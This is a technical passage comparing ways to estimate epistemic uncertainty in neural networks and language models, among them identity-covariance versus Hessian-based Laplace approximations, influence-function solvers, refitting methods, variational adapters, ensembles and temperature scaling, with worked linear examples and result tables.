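Suppose a linear model θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ has a noise variance of 1, a prior precision of 1, and nine training observations at each of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The exact variance is 0.1 at both inputs. Someone who has only the data at (1, 0) would compute variances of 0.1 and 1, and wrongly conclude that the model is ten times as uncertain at (0, 1). Using the identity as the covariance matrix gives a variance of 1 at both inputs, which is ten times too large but correctly treats them alike.

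Grünefeld and colleagues found the same effect in small classifiers with symmetrical problems. They estimated the curvature from the top or bottom half of the training data and compared the average uncertainty in the two halves of the input space. When the classes were concentric rings, the ratio of top to bottom uncertainty was 1.06 with the identity matrix, 0.05 with curvature from the top half and 19.10 with curvature from the bottom half. The identity did less well on an XOR pattern, where opposite corners share a class, with a ratio of 1.45, not much closer to 1 than the 0.62 from the top-half data.

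They then fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort posts from the 20 Newsgroups collection into 20 topics. They estimated curvature from posts in a single subject area, such as science, and compared the resulting uncertainties with those from a "full Hessian" that pooled all the areas. The table shows each method's rank correlation with this reference and, for each area, the ratio of its average uncertainty to the reference's. They scaled the ratios so that each row averages about 1, and a perfect method would have 1 in every area.

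| Source of the covariance | Rank correlation | Science | Computing | Recreation | Politics and religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative sample | 0.984 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.16 | 0.80 |
| Identity | 0.979 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.17 |
| Science posts | 0.962 | 0.66 | 1.15 | 0.72 | 1.46 |
| Recreation posts | 0.946 | 0.84 | 1.54 | 0.47 | 1.15 |
| Computing posts | 0.928 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 1.18 | 1.88 |
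| Politics and religion posts | 0.920 | 1.01 | 1.88 | 0.78 | 0.32 |

Each estimate from a single area gives too little uncertainty in that area. Adding more areas usually helped, but the estimate from one combination of three areas still varied across areas more than twice as much as the identity matrix did.

The test favours the identity, however. The reference is an empirical Fisher matrix for the classifier head alone, which has 15,380 weights. Each estimate used 200 posts, so it has curvature in at most 200 directions, and the pooled estimates have curvature in at most about a thousand. The reference covariance therefore equals the prior variance in more than nine directions out of ten, as the identity does in all of them. Estimates from 200 representative posts still did better than the identity. The argument about substitute data thus applies to the pretrained weights of other people's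 models, but not to adapters, because anyone who fine-tunes an adapter has the right data for its curvature.

### Does damping swamp the curvature?

Grünefeld and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that damping makes the inverse curvature of large models nearly proportional to the identity. Neither measures the curvature of a language model directly, and one contains evidence against the claim.

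*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) states a theorem that if the rank of H is far below the number of weights, (H + τI)⁻¹ is close to I/τ, with an error of about ‖H‖/τ², where ‖H‖ is the largest curvature. But that error formula holds only when ‖H‖ is small next to τ, which low rank doesn't ensure. For nine observations at (1, 1), H has eigenvalues 18 and 0. With τ = 1, (H + τI)⁻¹ gives a variance of 0.05 along (1, 1), while I/τ gives 1. Adding a million weights that never affect the output would make the rank tiny relative to the size of the matrix, but the error along (1, 1) would still be 0.95.

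The supporting evidence from Li and colleagues consists of simulated random matrices with up to 2,048 rows, and attribution scores for two fine-tuned models with 7 billion weights. The iterative solver LiSSA often gave almost the same scores as using no Hessian, but DataInf, another curvature method, did not. When the task was to match sentence-editing examples of the same type, DataInf was right for 39% of test examples on LLaMA2-7B, compared with 14% without a Hessian. But on Mistral-7B, it was right for only 32%, compared with 54% without a Hessian.

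Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, introduced that method. It replaces the inverse of an average of matrices with the average of their inverses, because the inverse for one training example has a simple formula. They report that LiSSA was unstable on a 13-billion-weight model and, after they rescaled the gradients, collapsed to the Hessian-free result. A likely reason is that the solver stopped too early. LiSSA starts with a vector v and repeatedly computes

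rⱼ = v + (I − M)rⱼ₋₁

where M is the damped curvature matrix. If M is very small, each step just adds another v, so ten steps return about 11v. This has the same direction as v, whatever the true inverse is.

On the same 13-billion-weight model, DataInf clearly beat the Hessian-free score. For each test problem, Kwon and colleagues checked how many of the training examples ranked most helpful were of the same type. For arithmetic problems with worked reasoning, the share was 99.6% with DataInf and 25.8% without a Hessian. They could also compute the exact damped scores for a smaller model, RoBERTa-large. On one dataset, the Hessian-free scores had a correlation of only 0.50 with the exact ones, whereas the correlation would be 1 if the damped inverse were proportional to the identity.

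These results come from influence functions, which never involve the flat directions. The identity matrix is accurate in those directions, and they contribute most of the variance for an unfamiliar input.

### What the identity leaves out

The identity method uses a covariance of I/τ, so it gives each prediction its prior variance and leaves out the reduction due to the training data. After nine observations at (1, 1), it gives a variance of 2 at both (1, 1) and (1, −1), but the exact variance at (1, 1) is 0.11.

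Leaving out the Hessian can give wrong variances even when most directions are flat, because gradients are not spread evenly over the directions. The earlier million-weight network has a curvature of 999 in 100 directions, zero in the rest and a prior precision of 1. If a familiar input has a gradient of length 1 with 99% of its squared length in the steep directions, and an unfamiliar input has a gradient of length 1 entirely in the flat directions, the exact variances are 0.011 and 1. Using the identity as the covariance gives 1 for both, although it is correct in 99.99% of directions.

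The uncertainty that differs between inputs may therefore lie in the flat directions. Measuring how much of a gradient lies in them requires knowing which directions are steep. The null-space posterior and the compressed Lanczos score use only this information, and both detected unfamiliar images well. No published experiment settles whether knowing the steep directions matters as much for a pretrained language model.

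The length of the gradient can still carry some information. Grünefeld and colleagues point out that training tends to shrink the loss gradients of examples the network has learned. An unfamiliar input may therefore have a longer gradient than a familiar one.

### Comparison with long sampling runs

Grünefeld and colleagues tested the gradient norm against Markov chain Monte Carlo on small problems, where long runs can sample the posterior. They avoided out-of-distribution detection as a test because distance from the training data doesn't guarantee epistemic uncertainty. For example, a linear classifier can have low uncertainty at a point far from its decision boundary. The table shows the rank correlation with the sampled variance.

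| Problem | Squared gradient norm | Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes, straight boundary | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Two classes, XOR pattern | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Two classes, concentric rings | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Regression, straight line | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Regression, nonlinear curve | 0.81 | 0.97 |

On three problems with more classes, the gradient norm scored between 0.91 and 0.97.

Curvature made almost no difference in classification but a large one in nonlinear regression, where the Hessian's eigenvalues ranged from 1 to 14,648. Much of this contrast probably arises because a classifier's output is a probability. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit, so the variance estimates with and without the Hessian both contain the factor p²(1 − p)². This factor is about 640 times larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.99, so it can dominate the ranking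 whatever the covariance is. A regression output has no such factor. The factor also means that an unfamiliar input with a confident prediction gets a small variance under either method.

They predicted that the identity would become more accurate with scale. On the ring problem, the rank correlation fell from 0.97 with 12 weights to 0.66 with 17,412, then recovered to 0.87 with about a million. A second study went up to 67 million weights and found rank correlations of at least 0.96 throughout. However, its reference posterior treated the weights as independent, so the comparison could not detect errors from ignoring interactions between them. The study's ordinary correlation also fell again in the largest models, from 0.79 at 266,244 weights to 0.70 at 67 million. The evidence for steady improvement up to the size of a language model is therefore weak.

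### Predicting wrong answers

Grünefeld and colleagues also tested whether the estimates predict wrong answers from four language models, the smallest with about a billion weights. They used TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, and TruthfulQA, which has questions about common misconceptions. The score is the AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer ranks as more uncertain than a correct one, so guessing scores 0.5. P(True) comes from asking the model whether its own answer is correct, and semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers.

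| Method | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Aleatoric, p(1 − p) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Epistemic, ‖g‖² | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Both combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The combined estimate had the best score on TruthfulQA, but most of its success came from the aleatoric part, which doesn't involve the gradient. The epistemic part alone was near chance on TriviaQA. The paper's explanation is that a model can remember a wrong fact as firmly as a right one. For Phi-4, one of the four models, the epistemic score on TriviaQA was 0.42, worse than guessing.

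The gradient method ran 46 to 107 times faster than the baselines, which generate several extra answers. The experiment didn't include the Laplace approximation, for lack of training data, so it doesn't show whether curvature would have helped.

Using the identity matrix in place of the Hessian also leaves the scale of the uncertainty unknown. Any multiple of the identity ranks inputs the same way, but error bars and comparisons between models require the right multiple. A classifier trained on three models' uncertainty scores to predict which answers were wrong did no better than chance on a fourth model.

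### Getting curvature by refitting

Other methods avoid building the matrix, but their results still reflect its effect. The table shows several of them applied to the linear model with nine observations at (1, 1), noise variance 1 and prior precision 1.

| Method | Variance at (1, 1) | Variance at (1, −1) | How curvature enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Laplace | 0.11 | 2 | inverse of the matrix |
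| Identity | 2 | 2 | it doesn't |
| Hessian-free Laplace | 0.11 | 2 | resistance to refitting |
| Self-supervised Laplace | 0.11 | 2 | log-determinant |
| Independent learned variances | 0.2 | 0.2 | loss under random noise |
| One noise scale for all weights | 0.2 | 0.2 | total curvature only |
| Ensemble without weight decay | 0 | 2 | training moves only steep directions |

*Hessian-Free Laplace in Bayesian Deep Learning* (McInerney and Kallus, 2024) estimates the variance from a second fit, which adds a small multiple λ of the prediction at x to the log-posterior and continues training from the trained weights. The variance is the change in the prediction divided by λ. For the input (1, −1) and λ = 0.01, refitting raises θ₁ by 0.01 and lowers θ₂ by 0.01, so the prediction rises by 0.02 and the variance is 2. At (1, 1), the nine observations constrain the prediction, so it rises by only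 0.00105 and the variance is 0.105.

The method works because training stops where the gradient of the extra term, λj, balances the change in the gradient of the loss, AΔθ. Here j is the gradient of the prediction and A is the curvature matrix with the prior included. The weights move by λA⁻¹j, so the prediction changes by λjᵀA⁻¹j, which is λ times the Laplace variance. Conjugate gradients solve the same equation, AΔθ = λj. Refitting accounts for the full Hessian, including the part that the GGN drops, but it needs the training data and a new fit for every input. If the original training stopped before a minimum, some of the change in the prediction will come from continued training, and dividing by a small λ will magnify that error.

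To avoid a separate fit for each input, McInerney and Kallus also refit once, using the average prediction over many inputs. This instead measures the average covariance between the prediction at x and the predictions at all the chosen inputs. For the pair (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the two predictions cancel, so the refit changes nothing. Using absolute values of the predictions fixes this case. They tested the method only on toy regression problems with one input, using networks with 50 hidden units. In a gap between two clusters of data on a sine wave, the nominal 95% intervals covered 92.5% of the points with this method and with the full Hessian, and 88.8% with the GGN.

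*Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* refits the network with its own prediction as an extra training example. The log-probability of that prediction is the resulting change in the log-likelihood and log-prior, minus half the change in the log-determinant of the curvature. In the linear model, adding the prediction at (1, −1) does not change the weights, but it raises the determinant from 19 to 57. This threefold increase gives a new label a variance of 3, the epistemic variance of 2 plus the noise variance of 1. All the information about epistemic uncertainty comes from the determinant here, so the method is not Hessian-free, and larger networks need a diagonal or K-FAC approximation of the curvature.

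A faster version skips the refit and only adds the new input's curvature. On simulated data whose noise varied with the input, its widest intervals were too narrow. The version with refitting was unstable and depended on the curvature approximation. The paper still reports better calibration than the ordinary Laplace approximation on a range of regression tasks.

### Learning the covariance during training

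Variational inference makes the covariance part of training. It looks for the Gaussian that minimises the expected loss on the data plus the KL divergence from the prior. Suppose a weight has curvature h and receives noise of variance s². On average, the noise raises the loss by ½hs². Adding the KL divergence and leaving out constants gives

½hs² + ½τs² − ½ log s²

which is smallest at s² = 1/(h + τ). This is the diagonal Laplace variance, although nobody computed a second derivative, and it ignores interactions between weights in the same way. In a real network, the result reflects the average curvature over the region that the noise reaches, which may be more useful than the curvature at a single point.

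*BLoB* (2024) applies this method to language-model adapters. It learns a mean and a variance for every entry of W_down, the matrix that compresses a layer's input, and keeps a single value for each entry of W_up. During training, it samples new noise and adjusts the means and variances together. On the small Winogrande dataset, averaging predictions over ten samples instead of using the mean weights alone lowered the ECE from 20.6% to 9.4%, but also lowered accuracy from 70.9% to 69.1%.

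According to *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), BLoB learns 1.4 times as many parameters as a plain adapter. The paper's method, ScalaBL, reduces this number by sampling in a space with one dimension per unit of rank, so a rank-8 adapter needs eight random numbers. The adapter matrices then map them to the full weights. Sampling this way restricts the uncertainty to very few directions in each layer.

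Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, give each adapter matrix a small random matrix that controls its distribution. They pass the random matrix through a normalising flow, an invertible function that reshapes a Gaussian into a more flexible distribution. The posterior can therefore have correlations and curved shapes that BLoB's independent Gaussians cannot represent. If the noise shrinks to zero, the method becomes ordinary LoRA. It adds about 0.42 million parameters and 20% to the training time. They report reductions in ECE of up to 84%, but they also used label smoothing, which trains a model towards slightly less confident answers and can lower overconfidence by itself.

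IVON, short for Improved Variational Online Newton, builds the same idea into an optimiser. At each step, it adds random noise to the weights and estimates each weight's curvature by multiplying the resulting gradient by the noise and dividing by the noise variance. If a weight has a curvature of 10 and the noise moves it 0.1 from its minimum, the gradient is 1. With a noise variance of 0.01, the estimate is 1 × 0.1/0.01 = 10. IVON averages these noisy estimates over many steps and uses the average to scale its updates and set each weight's variance. It computes no second derivatives, but it stores a diagonal curvature estimate.

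### One noise scale, ensembles and temperature

Training-free Bayesianisation adds noise of a single size to the weights of a trained adapter. According to Samplawski and colleagues, a binary search finds the largest noise that keeps performance on a reference dataset within a set tolerance. The size of the noise therefore depends only on the total curvature. In the linear model, if the loss may rise by 0.1 per example, every weight gets a variance of 0.1. The steep direction sets this limit, so the flat direction gets far too little variance. The method is thus close to using the identity covariance with a scale chosen from data.

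Deep ensembles never compute curvature, but curvature still affects their predictions because training moves weights only in directions that change the loss. If each member of an ensemble of linear models starts from random weights of variance 1 and trains without weight decay, all members end with θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 but keep their initial difference θ₁ − θ₂. Their predictions agree at (1, 1) and have a variance of 2 at (1, −1), as in the null-space posterior. The variance in the flat direction comes from the initial weights, so the initialisation acts as the prior.

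Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number, can correct average overconfidence without any curvature estimate. It cannot rank inputs by epistemic uncertainty, because it contains no information about uncertainty in the weights. Suppose two inputs both have a logit of 2 in a two-class problem, and the Laplace variance of the logit is 0.1 for one and 10 for the other. The Laplace approximation gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.71, while a temperature of 1.5 gives 0.79 for both. With two classes, temperature scaling never changes how the network ranks its predictions by confidence.
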